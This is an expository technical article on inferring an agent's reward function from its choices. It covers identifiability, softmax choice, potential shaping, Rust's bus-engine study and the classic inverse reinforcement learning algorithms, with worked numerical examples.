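# Inferring an agent's reward function from its choices when the rewards are hidden: what can be estimated and what cannot

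## What the observer sees and what a guarantee means

An observer who wants to infer an agent's reward function has a record of the agent's choices but not of the reward from each one, and has to reconstruct those rewards from the choices. Economists have studied versions of this problem since 1938. Computer scientists took it up in 1998 and call it inverse reinforcement learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives two typical cases. A labour economist watches workers choose between job offers and wants the utility function behind their choices. An engineer watches expert drivers in traffic and wants a reward function that would make a machine drive as they do.

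The agent can be a person, an animal, a company or a piece of software. In the simplest case, it already knows what each option is worth to it. An agent that is still learning its rewards leaves a different sort of record. An observer who can pay the agent to choose differently can learn more than one who only watches.

### Terms

A *reward function* assigns a number to each option, or to each action in each situation (or *state*), and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, if a commuter turns left at the bridge nine mornings in ten, their policy gives "left" a probability of 0.9 in the state "at the bridge".

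A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of choices that have consequences. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. For the commuter, the states are junctions, the actions are turns, the transition probabilities give the chance that a turn leads into a jam, and the reward might be minus one for every minute on the road. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

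Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the inference problem inside this model. The agent computes a policy from a reward function that the observer doesn't know. The observer sees the policy and must find a reward function as similar as possible to the true one. Every method for doing this needs what they call a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent gets from rewards to choices.

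A *bandit* is a simpler setting with no changing state, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among fixed options, called arms, each with its own average reward. Someone new in town who eats every night at one of three restaurants faces a bandit. The *gap* of an arm is the best arm's average reward minus its own, so if the restaurants are worth 5, 3 and 0 on average, the two worse ones have gaps of 2 and 5. *Regret* is how much less the agent earned than it would have by always choosing the best arm. If the diner goes to the best restaurant on 80 of 100 nights, the middle one on 15 and the worst one on 5, the regret is 15 × 2 + 5 × 5 = 55. A *no-regret agent* is one whose average regret per round goes to zero. For example, if total regret is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, the average has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues,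 2022) introduced the name "inverse bandit" for the problem of recovering the average rewards from the sequence of chosen arms alone.

Real agents seldom pick the best option every time, and the usual way to model this is *softmax choice*. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(a)).$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, including any discounted future rewards, and $\beta$ measures how sharply the agent favours better actions. Its inverse, $1/\beta$, is the noise level. At a very high noise level, the agent picks almost at random, and as the noise level approaches zero, the agent becomes a perfect maximiser. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this choice rule the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Its characteristic property is that the relative odds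 of two actions depend only on the difference between their values, regardless of what other actions are available. Pitis notes that this breaks down when some actions are near-copies of one another.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares two justifications for the softmax formula. Econometricians assume that the agent chooses perfectly but acts partly on considerations the observer cannot see. If these follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the choices look like softmax. Machine learning researchers assume that the agent values randomness itself, through a bonus for spreading its choices. Both accounts give the same choice probabilities.

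### Three options worth 5, 3 and 0

Suppose an agent chooses again and again among options A, B and C, worth 5, 3 and 0 to it, and knows these values.

If the agent is a perfect maximiser, it takes A every time. After a thousand choices, the observer knows only that no option has a higher reward than A. The values (5, 3, 0) fit this record, but so do (5, 4.9, −1000) and even (5, 5, 5), since an agent with no preference may also always take A. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes more generally that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. The *feasible reward set* is the set of all reward functions compatible with the behaviour under the assumed model of the agent. Here it contains every triple in which A's value is the largest or tied for largest.

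Observing the agent for longer will not help. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove this with two candidate reward functions that both fit an agent who always takes the same action. With three options, the candidates are (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). They are about 0.82 apart, so any guess is at least about 0.41 away from one of them, however many choices the observer sees. The same problem arises in Markov decision processes, not only in bandits. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that Stuart Russell had noted in 1998 that perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

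A softmax agent's choices reveal more about its rewards, because it sometimes takes B and, less often, C. The table shows its choice probabilities for several sets of values.

| Values of A, B, C | Noise level | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 0 | 2 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% |
| 15, 13, 10 | 2 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% |
| 10, 6, 0 | 2 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 10, 6, 0 | 4 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% |

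Adding 10 to every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies all three exponentials by the same factor, which cancels. A perfect maximiser would also make the same choices, so no record of choices from either kind of agent can reveal the added constant.

If the rewards double to (10, 6, 0), a perfect maximiser still takes A every time, so the observer cannot detect the change. The softmax agent chooses A more often, 88 per cent of the time instead of 69, but if its noise level also doubles, its choice probabilities are exactly what they were before. An observer who doesn't know the noise level therefore cannot tell an agent with strong preferences and high noise from one with mild preferences and low noise.

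The choice probabilities still determine the relative sizes of the gaps between values. The logarithm of the odds of A against B is $\beta(5-3) = 1$, and for A against C it is $\beta(5-0) = 2.5$. An observer who knows that $\beta$ is 0.5 can recover the gaps of 2 and 5. One who doesn't know $\beta$ can still learn that C falls short of A by two and a half times as much as B does. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. Three probabilities that sum to one provide two free numbers, but three values and a noise level make four unknowns, so two remain undetermined, which are the additive constant and the scale.

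Researchers usually deal with the constant by convention. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the sum of the rewards, and Guo and colleagues let the observer know the best arm's average reward. This is harmless in a bandit, but the corresponding convention in a Markov decision process fixes the reward of one reference action in every state. That requires one assumption per state, and Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". If the assumed rewards are wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still return the wrong rewards. This is possible because a larger family of changes, called potential shaping, adjusts rewards state by state without altering behaviour.

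### Identification, consistency and error

Claims that a method "recovers the reward" can mean at least three things, and papers do not always keep them apart.

One is *identification*, or whether the behaviour would determine the reward if the observer had unlimited data. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term in 1949. Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that Koopmans wanted to ask what would still be uncertain if the investigator already knew the exact probabilities that generate the observations, which no finite sample can provide. More observations reduce sampling error, but only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can reduce an identification problem. In the example, B's gap is not identifiable from the choices of a perfect maximiser. It is identifiable from those of a softmax agent if the noise level is known, but only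 up to scale if the noise level is unknown.

An observer who cannot identify the reward may still be able to answer some questions about it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that a quantity is identified if it is the same for every reward function that fits the observed choices. For example, if option A is no longer available, every set of values and noise levels that matches the 69, 25 and 6 per cent predicts that the softmax agent will take B about 82 per cent of the time. The observer can make that forecast without determining the constant or the scale, but it depends on the softmax assumption.

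An estimator, the procedure that turns data into an estimate, is *consistent* if its estimates converge to the true value as observations accumulate. Identification makes consistency possible but does not guarantee it. For example, an observer might know that A is worth 5 and set the other values in proportion to how often the agent picks them. As the data grow, the estimates converge to 5, 1.84 and 0.41. They are in the right order, but the last two are wrong, and more data will not correct them.

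Published methods have had this defect. In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) studied a closely related problem, with examples such as estimating how a homeowner weighs comfort against energy use from noisy thermostat settings. They proved that two existing methods, which look for parameters that make the noisy decisions as close to optimal as possible, converge to incorrect values. Their own formulation estimates the parameters together with the noise-free decisions behind the data. It is consistent, but solving it exactly is NP-hard, so the computation can become infeasible as the problem grows. They also distinguish converging to the true parameters from converging to the best available predictions, the second of which is enough for an observer who only wants forecasts.

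The remaining kind of guarantee concerns the size of the *error after n observations*. For the softmax agent above, with a known noise level of 2, the natural estimate of the gap between A and C (truly 5) is typically off by about 0.9 after 100 choices and by about 0.09 after 10,000. If the noise level is 0.5 instead, the gap is still identifiable and the estimator is still consistent, but the agent takes C only about once in 22,400 choices. A record of 1,000 choices will then most likely not contain C, in which case the estimated gap is infinite. In general, the observer has to wait longer for an informative mistake as the agent gets closer to always choosing the best option.

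A *finite-sample guarantee* puts a ceiling on the error at a given n. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one for softmax agents. For an agent that already knows its rewards, and with the sum of the rewards and $\beta$ known, it implies that after $n$ choices among $K$ options the largest error in any value is, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, no more than

$$\frac{2}{\beta\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2Kn/\epsilon)}{n}},$$

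where $\kappa$ is the smallest probability of any option, true or observed, whichever is lower. The error falls roughly with the square root of $n$, and the $\kappa$ in the denominator is the price of rare choices. Such bounds tend to be cautious. With a noise level of 2, 10,000 choices and 95 per cent confidence, the ceiling is about 3.7, on a scale where the best and worst options differ by 5. The typical error in C's value at that point is about 0.06. So the formula is a better guide to what makes the problem hard than to how many choices an observer actually needs.

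In practice too, a parameter can be identifiable but far from usable. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) studies how to measure how closely decision-makers, including language models, follow expected-utility theory. It describes a parameter that is provably identifiable once the data include a varied set of lotteries. At the study's sample sizes, and with the number of choices held equal, including these lotteries narrowed the parameter's confidence interval by about 0.8 per cent and did not reduce its typical error.

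### Why not just copy the policy

Copying an agent's behaviour is easier than inferring its reward function. With enough data, an observer can learn which action the agent takes in each state without assuming that the agent is rational or has a reward function. An observer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour in the environment where it was recorded has little reason to infer the rewards.

A copied policy is much less useful when the environment changes. The commuter's policy is to turn left at the bridge. Once the bridge closes, that policy doesn't help to find the best detour, but knowing how the commuter weighs time against distance does. Rawat and Rust describe a large-scale example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax had varied so little that nobody could tell from past behaviour what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers'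 preferences under the existing tax and computed how people would buy and trade cars under different taxes. Their model predicts that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

The prediction is only as good as the inferred reward, and a perfect fit to past behaviour is weak evidence that this reward is correct. Rawat and Rust show that an observer can always use the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities as the reward and reproduce the policy exactly. But those logarithms already include the future consequences of each action in the old environment, so the forecast goes wrong when the consequences change.

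Another reason to infer the reward is to do better than the agent. The softmax agent with a noise level of 2 earns 4.2 per choice on average, and so does a perfect copy of it, while an assistant who knows that A is best can earn 5. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the noise is, which the observer can't tell from the choices. If the agent picks B by mistake, the assistant helps. But if the agent picks B for a reason the observer can't see, such as a craving for noodles that evening, its own choices are worth about 5.7 per round to it, and an assistant who always serves A makes it worse off.

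The observer may also want to know what the agent is pursuing, for its own sake. Skalse and Abate note that a reward function inferred for imitation need not match the agent's real aims if it helps the observer imitate the agent, but one inferred to understand the agent must match them. They also prove that, under the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity is harmless if the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment it came from, but that this is not guaranteed in a new environment. For example, two perfect maximisers that value options A, B and C at (5, 3, 0) and (5, 0, 3) leave identical records as long as A is available, because both always choose it. If A is removed, the first chooses B and the second chooses C.

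## Utilities from choices in economics, 1938 to 2002

Nobody can observe how much satisfaction a shopper gets from a basket of goods. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases alone, an approach economists call revealed preference. A shopper who buys one basket when another was affordable likes the first at least as much, and so should not buy the second on a day when the first costs less.

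Suppose a shopper buys only coffee and tea. In the first week a packet of coffee costs 2 and a packet of tea 1, and the shopper buys 4 coffees and 1 tea. In the second week the prices swap, and the shopper buys 1 coffee and 4 teas. Each basket cost 9 when the shopper bought it, and the other would have cost 6, so in both weeks the shopper could have bought the other basket and had 3 left over. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good can make both purchases the best available.

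Longer lists can hide contradictions that no single pair shows, for instance when three purchases rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Write $p_t$ for the prices at purchase $t$ and $x_t$ for the basket. Purchase $t$ ranks $x_t$ at least as high as any basket that cost no more at prices $p_t$. The list is consistent if, whenever a chain of such rankings leads from $x_t$ down to $x_s$, basket $x_t$ was not strictly cheaper than $x_s$ at prices $p_s$. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases is consistent in this sense exactly when some increasing utility function makes every purchase the best affordable one. (The wording of the condition here follows Hal Varian's version of 1982.) The proof constructs such a function. It finds a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each purchase such that $u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t)$ for every pair,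 and then sets

$$U(x) = \min_t \big[u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x - x_t)\big].$$

Afriat's construction may not recover the shopper's own utility function. If the shopper had swapped the two baskets, buying more of whichever drink was cheaper, each basket would have cost 6 and the alternative 9, so the purchases would be consistent. With both $u_t$ set to 6 and both $\lambda_t$ to 1, the construction gives the smaller of $2c+t$ and $c+2t$ as the utility of $c$ coffees and $t$ teas. But $\sqrt{c}+\sqrt{t}$ also fits both purchases. The first function ranks 8 coffees and no tea above 1 coffee and 4 teas (8 against 6), while the second ranks it below (2.83 against 3). More purchases at other prices would narrow down the ranking but would never determine the size of the utilities, because squaring every utility leaves every purchase unchanged.

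### Random utility

A single careless purchase can also violate Afriat's condition, and then no utility function fits the agent's choices. Economists borrowed a model from psychology that can accommodate such purchases, and Daniel McFadden made it a standard statistical tool in the 1970s. The agent values option $a$ at $v_a + \varepsilon_a$, where $v_a$ is fixed and $\varepsilon_a$ is random, and takes the option with the largest total. The agent knows the taste shocks $\varepsilon_a$ when it chooses, but the observer knows only their distribution.

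The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, under which a shock falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the choice probabilities from this. Suppose the total for option $k$ comes to $x$, which has density $e^{-(x-v_k)}\exp(-e^{-(x-v_k)})$. Option $k$ wins if every other total is lower, and for option $i$ that has probability $\exp(-e^{-(x-v_i)})$. Multiplying these terms together and adding up over all values of $x$ gives

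$$P(k) = \int e^{v_k - x}\exp(-S e^{-x})\,dx = \frac{e^{v_k}}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_i e^{v_i}.$$

This is softmax choice with a noise level of 1. The sum $S$ cancels when the observer compares two options, so

$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = v_a - v_b.$$

Afriat could infer only a ranking from purchases. Choice frequencies also give the sizes of the differences in utility. This extra information comes from the assumed shocks, which serve as the unit of measurement.

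### Harold Zurcher's buses

Choices with future consequences need more than this. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace worn engines. Zurcher supplied ten years of records on 162 buses, with monthly odometer readings and a repair diary. Rust used the 104 buses in the four most recently bought groups, which gave 8,156 monthly decisions to keep or replace an engine.

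In the model, the cost of keeping an engine rises with its mileage, and replacing it costs a lump sum and resets the mileage to zero. Without shocks, the best policy is to replace every engine at the same mileage, but the records show that Zurcher replaced some at 82,400 miles and others at 387,300. Rust attributed this spread to shocks, which represent things that Zurcher knew but the records omit, such as a failed component or a workshop with no free bay. He did not treat the spread as error, because a model that assumes optimal choices cannot consistently assume random departures from them.

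The estimation has two loops. The outer loop tries different values for the costs. For each trial, the inner loop solves Zurcher's entire planning problem over 90 mileage bands and computes the probability of his actual decisions. The outer loop keeps the costs that make those decisions most probable. On an IBM PC, one trial took about four minutes.

The results explained a puzzle in the records. Engines for the newer buses cost about 25 per cent more to replace, yet Zurcher replaced them on average 57,600 miles sooner. Choices alone don't determine the scale of the costs, so the estimates come out in units of the shocks. Rust converted them to dollars using a figure from outside the choice data, the $9,499 that a replacement on a newer bus actually cost. Zurcher acted as if monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses (the paper's own coefficients give $3.91)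 but by only $1.70 on the older ones.

The discount factor was harder to estimate, and Rust set it at 0.9999 a month. At 0, Zurcher would care only about the current month, and the same decisions would imply that running costs on the newer buses rise by about $126 per 5,000 miles. If costs rise in a straight line, the forward-looking model fits these buses somewhat better (p = 0.03). When Rust let the cost curve take any shape, the two discount factors fitted equally well, to three decimal places. The short-sighted model is doubtful mainly because $126 is implausible. The choice of discount factor affects forecasts. For the older buses, both models predict the same demand for engines at the price the company actually paid, but the short-sighted model predicts a much steeper fall in demand as the price rises.

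The estimated replacement cost also depends on the shape of the cost curve. At zero mileage, keeping and replacing an engine lead to the same future, so the log odds between them would give the replacement cost directly. But the estimate for the newer buses, 11.7 shock units, implies that Zurcher would replace a brand-new engine about once in 124,000 months, and the records for those buses cover only 3,864 months, too few to measure that rate. The estimate therefore depends on choices about worn engines and the assumption that costs rise in a straight line. When asked which of several replacement curves best described his behaviour, Zurcher chose those from the straight-line and square-root cost models, which gives the assumption some support.

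Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, reproduced all twelve of the original estimates, and correcting discrepancies in the data processing changed them only modestly. The assumptions behind them are less secure. For the newer buses, though not the older ones, Rust's own test rejected the assumption that shocks are unrelated from month to month.

### From choice probabilities to values

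In *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, Hotz and Miller (1993) showed how to avoid solving the whole planning problem for every trial, which becomes too slow when there are many states. In a dynamic model with Gumbel shocks, the log ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference between two values $Q(s,a)$, each of which includes the discounted future. Hotz and Miller proved that choice probabilities determine these differences for any known shock distribution with a density, although other distributions seldom give a simple formula. The observer can therefore count how often agents choose each action in each state, convert the frequencies into value differences, and use later choice frequencies to estimate the value of the future.

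They applied their method to married couples' choices about contraception, using a 1975 survey. Sterilisation is irreversible, so it ends the sequence of decisions, and in their simplest example its value is just what the couple expects from the children they already have. The observer can value the other options relative to sterilisation by looking one period ahead. The estimator is consistent, and its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Rawat and Rust note that noise in the estimated frequencies makes the final estimates less precise than those from Rust's method.

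### Why values do not determine rewards

Value differences are still not rewards. An action can be attractive because it pays now or because it leads somewhere good, and the log ratios do not separate the two. For a softmax agent with a noise level of 1 and discount factor $\gamma$,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $V(s)$ is what the agent expects to get from state $s$ onwards. Potential shaping picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and changes the reward to

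$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a].$$

The agent's behaviour stays the same. To see this, try $\tilde Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ as the new values. Adding $\Phi(s)$ to every action's value in a state adds $\Phi(s)$ to $V(s)$, so $\tilde V = V + \Phi$. Then

$$\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde V(s')\mid s,a] = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a] = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s),$$

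because the two terms in $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ cancel. So $\tilde Q$ solves the equations for the new reward. With a discount factor below 1 these have only one solution, so $\tilde Q$ is the agent's value function. In the softmax formula, the factor $e^{\Phi(s)}$ multiplies the exponential of every action in state $s$ and drops out. The same argument works at any noise level.

A small example has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, which always succeed. The agent gets a reward of 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9, with $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=10$.

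| Action | True reward | Shaped reward | True value Q | Shaped value Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 9.84 | 9.84 | 33.5% |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | −9 | 10.53 | 10.53 | 66.5% |
| Stay in B | 1 | 2 | 11.53 | 21.53 | 84.4% |
| Switch from B to A | 0 | 10 | 9.84 | 19.84 | 15.6% |

Under the shaped rewards, an agent that enters B loses 9 and gains 10 if it leaves one step later. Discounting reduces the 10 to 9, so the loss and gain cancel. The two reward functions produce identical records as long as switching works, even though the shaped rewards, read on their own, describe an agent that hates entering B and loves leaving it.

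Now suppose the route between the states closes, so that "switch" leaves the agent where it is, but each action keeps its reward. In B, the true rewards now favour "stay" by 1, so the agent chooses it 73 per cent of the time. The shaped rewards favour "switch" by 8, so they predict that the agent will choose "stay" only about once in 3,000 choices.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what an observer must assume to recover rewards from choices. In a two-period model, they fix the discount factor, the shock distribution, and one reference action's current reward and next-period value in every state. Exactly one set of other rewards then fits the choice probabilities. If the observer fixes these quantities differently, another set of rewards fits equally well. Kang states the infinite-horizon version, crediting Magnac and Thesmar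 as well as Cao and colleagues. When the transitions, discount factor and shock distribution are known, two reward functions produce the same softmax behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping.

The "only if" half takes a few lines. If two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ produce the same choice probabilities, the log ratios match, so $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ in each state by an amount that is the same for every action. Call it $\Phi(s)$. Then $V_1$ and $V_2$ also differ by $\Phi(s)$, and subtracting one value equation from the other leaves

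$$r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a].$$

The observer therefore has one number too few for each state. The example has four rewards to find but only two free probabilities, one for each state.

An irreversible action such as sterilisation makes the computation easier, but Magnac and Thesmar show that it does not supply the missing numbers. They also show how to recover the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to the future. The observer needs to know of two situations that differ in their future prospects but give an action the same current value relative to the reference action. The observer can then infer the discount factor from how behaviour differs between the two situations. Inference is harder when the data pool agents with lasting differences in taste. With two unobserved types, the behaviour of one can be almost arbitrary and still fit the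 data.

Kang proves that in Markov decision processes, an agent with a bonus for randomness behaves exactly like one with Gumbel shocks, so these results from economics also apply to maximum-entropy methods in machine learning.

### When one action's reward is known

The standard remedy relies on the observer already knowing the reward for one action in each state. In the example, suppose the observer knows that switching has a reward of 0 in both states and sees the probabilities in the table. The observer can then calculate the rewards for staying in three steps.

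1. The log ratios give the value differences. Staying is worth $\log(0.335/0.665) = -0.69$ relative to switching in A, and $\log(0.844/0.156) = 1.69$ in B.
2. The softmax formula implies that $V(s) = Q(s,\text{switch}) - \log \pi(\text{switch}\mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the choice probability. Since switching pays nothing now, its value is 0.9 times the value of the other state. This gives $V(A) = 0.9\,V(B) + 0.41$ and $V(B) = 0.9\,V(A) + 1.86$, with the solution $V(A) = 10.94$ and $V(B) = 11.70$.
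3. The value of switching is therefore 10.53 in A and 9.84 in B. Adding the differences from step 1 gives 9.84 for staying in A and 11.53 for staying in B. Subtracting the discounted future, 0.9 × 10.94 and 0.9 × 11.70, leaves rewards of 0 and 1.

With more states, step 2 becomes a larger set of linear equations, still with exactly one solution.

If the observer gets the known reward wrong by the same amount in every state, all the other rewards shift by that amount, which is harmless, but an error in only some states is harmful. Suppose the observer believes that switching from B to A has a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. The same steps now give 0.47 for staying in A and 1.53 for staying in B. These rewards reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly, so no amount of data from this environment will reveal the mistake. If the route closes, an observer using these rewards will predict that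 the agent chooses "stay" 62 per cent of the time in A and 63 per cent in B, when the true figures are 50 and 73 per cent.

Kang calls the assumption a normalization, meaning that it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. The mistake that Rawat and Rust warn about is so hard to catch because the assumption is consistent with any behaviour and so cannot be tested by observing what the agent does. For an observer who wants to know the rewards themselves, the assumption is a factual claim about the agent that needs separate evidence.

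Some forecasts are correct even with a wrong value. If a subsidy of known size makes staying in A more attractive and the transitions stay the same, the observer adds the subsidy to the inferred reward. The true and inferred rewards still differ only by potential shaping, so they predict the same response.

The known reward is more believable in some cases than in others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time and can stop whenever they like. Lee and colleagues set the reward for leaving at zero, which determines the reward for reading on. That is reasonable if whatever readers do instead is worth about the same to them at every point in the story. If long stories tend to lose readers to other books, part of the appeal of those books will wrongly appear in the estimates as a fault in the later episodes.

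## Inverse reinforcement learning and the choice among many rewards, from 1998

Stuart Russell brought the problem to artificial intelligence in 1998, in a short paper on learning agents. He asked how to infer a reward function from behavior, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and works out how to behave. One use was the study of humans and animals, whose rewards are hidden. A foraging bee might weigh nectar against distance, wind and predators, and a biologist has to infer those weights from its flights. Another use was engineering, since it is easier to show a machine how to drive than to specify a reward function for driving well. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down such a function.

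Economists had dealt with the many rewards that fit the same behaviour by assuming that they already knew some of them. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods instead add a rule that selects one reward from those that fit the behaviour. These rules differ considerably, and several come with proofs, mostly about how well a machine will perform with the selected reward.

### The feasible set as linear inequalities

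Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the whole feasible set for a perfect maximiser. The observer knows the agent's policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor $\gamma$, and the reward depends only on the state. Label the actions so that $a_1$ is whatever the agent does in each state. Its policy is optimal exactly when every other action $a$ satisfies

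$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for each state. Each row of $P_{a_1}$ gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes its usual action, $P_a$ does the same for the alternative, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ equals the state values $V$, because the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$. The condition therefore reduces to $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$ in every state. Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is the usual test of optimality with the current reward cancelled, since the agent collects that reward whichever action it takes.

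Setting $R = 0$ makes the left side zero, so the zero reward always satisfies the condition, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also notes. Any constant reward satisfies it too, because the rows of both tables sum to one, so the constant cancels when one table is subtracted from the other. Adding two solutions, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another solution.

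Suppose the earlier options A, B and C, worth 5, 3 and 0, are restaurants. The state is where the agent is eating, and each night it can go to any of the three. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always goes to A has values of 50, 48 and 45 in the three states. The inequalities reduce to $R(A) \ge R(B)$ and $R(A) \ge R(C)$, which don't determine whether B or C has the higher reward.

To choose among the solutions, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes the reward that most clearly separates the agent's policy from the alternatives. This reward maximises the sum, across all states, of the margin by which the agent's action beats the next best one. Without a limit on the rewards, the observer could increase this sum indefinitely by scaling them up. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two additions that make the method workable, a cap on the rewards and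 a penalty on their total size. The penalty favours rewards of zero in most states. The result is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

In the restaurant example, with rewards between −1 and 1, a light penalty gives (1, −1, −1) for A, B and C. A heavier penalty gives (1, 0, 0), and an even heavier one gives the zero reward again. All three answers make the agent's behaviour optimal, which is all the method guarantees, but none ranks B above C, as the true values do when scaled to a maximum of 1: (1, 0.6, 0).

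### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng gave up on recovering the reward and proved something about performance instead. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The observer doesn't know the weights $w$. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$. The policy's expected reward is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If a machine's totals are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$, then for any weights of length at most 1,

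$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \varepsilon.$$

So the machine earns nearly as much as the expert on the expert's own reward function, even though nobody knows that function. This holds even if the expert isn't optimal.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls to $\varepsilon$, and some random mixture of the collected policies then matches the expert's totals. The number of rounds, like the number of demonstrations, grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If the features can only approximate the true reward, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in the approximation.

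Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm need not recover the reward, and the restaurant example shows why. With one feature per restaurant, an agent that starts in A and stays there has totals of (10, 0, 0). If the algorithm begins with "always go to C", whose totals are (1, 0, 9), the first weights are (0.71, 0, −0.71). The best policy for these weights is "always go to A", which matches the agent perfectly, so the algorithm stops. If it begins with "always go to B", it also matches the agent perfectly and stops at the same point, but with weights of (0.71, −0.71, 0), which rank C above B. If A then closes, a machine that relies on the second set of weights goes to C, the worst restaurant.

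Real demonstrations also contain mistakes, which the margin approach handles poorly. Rawat and Rust relay an objection from Brian Ziebart and colleagues that the approach requires the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed margin, although experts are sometimes careless and the features always leave out something the experts cared about.

### A prior over rewards

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single reward estimate with a probability distribution over reward functions. The observer assigns each reward function a prior probability before seeing any behaviour, then weights it by how probable it makes the agent's choices under a softmax model. The result is a posterior distribution, from which a computer can draw samples. If the posterior is wide, the observer knows that the reward is uncertain.

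More data narrow the posterior only where rewards predict different choices. When two rewards predict the same choices, every observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the prior still determines their relative odds. Suppose the observer of a softmax agent knows the noise level and starts with independent normal priors on the values of A, B and C, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. As choices accumulate, the estimated gaps from A to B and from A to C approach the correct 2 and 5. The average of the three values keeps its prior distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.7. The estimates therefore approach 2.33, 0.33 and −2.67. In a bandit the prior determines only the constant added to all the values, but in a Markov decision process it also determines any potential shaping that it allows, which does affect forecasts.

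The Bayesian view also shows that the earlier maximum-margin rule implicitly assumes that most states carry little or no reward. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that the reward this rule selects is the most probable one under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

### Maximum entropy

Many policies can match the agent's feature totals, which Abbeel and Ng had used. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues chose the most random of these policies, measured by its entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. They followed the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued in 1957 that the distribution with the highest entropy assumes the least beyond what the data require. The result is a softmax policy, and the feature weights are the multipliers that enforce the match.

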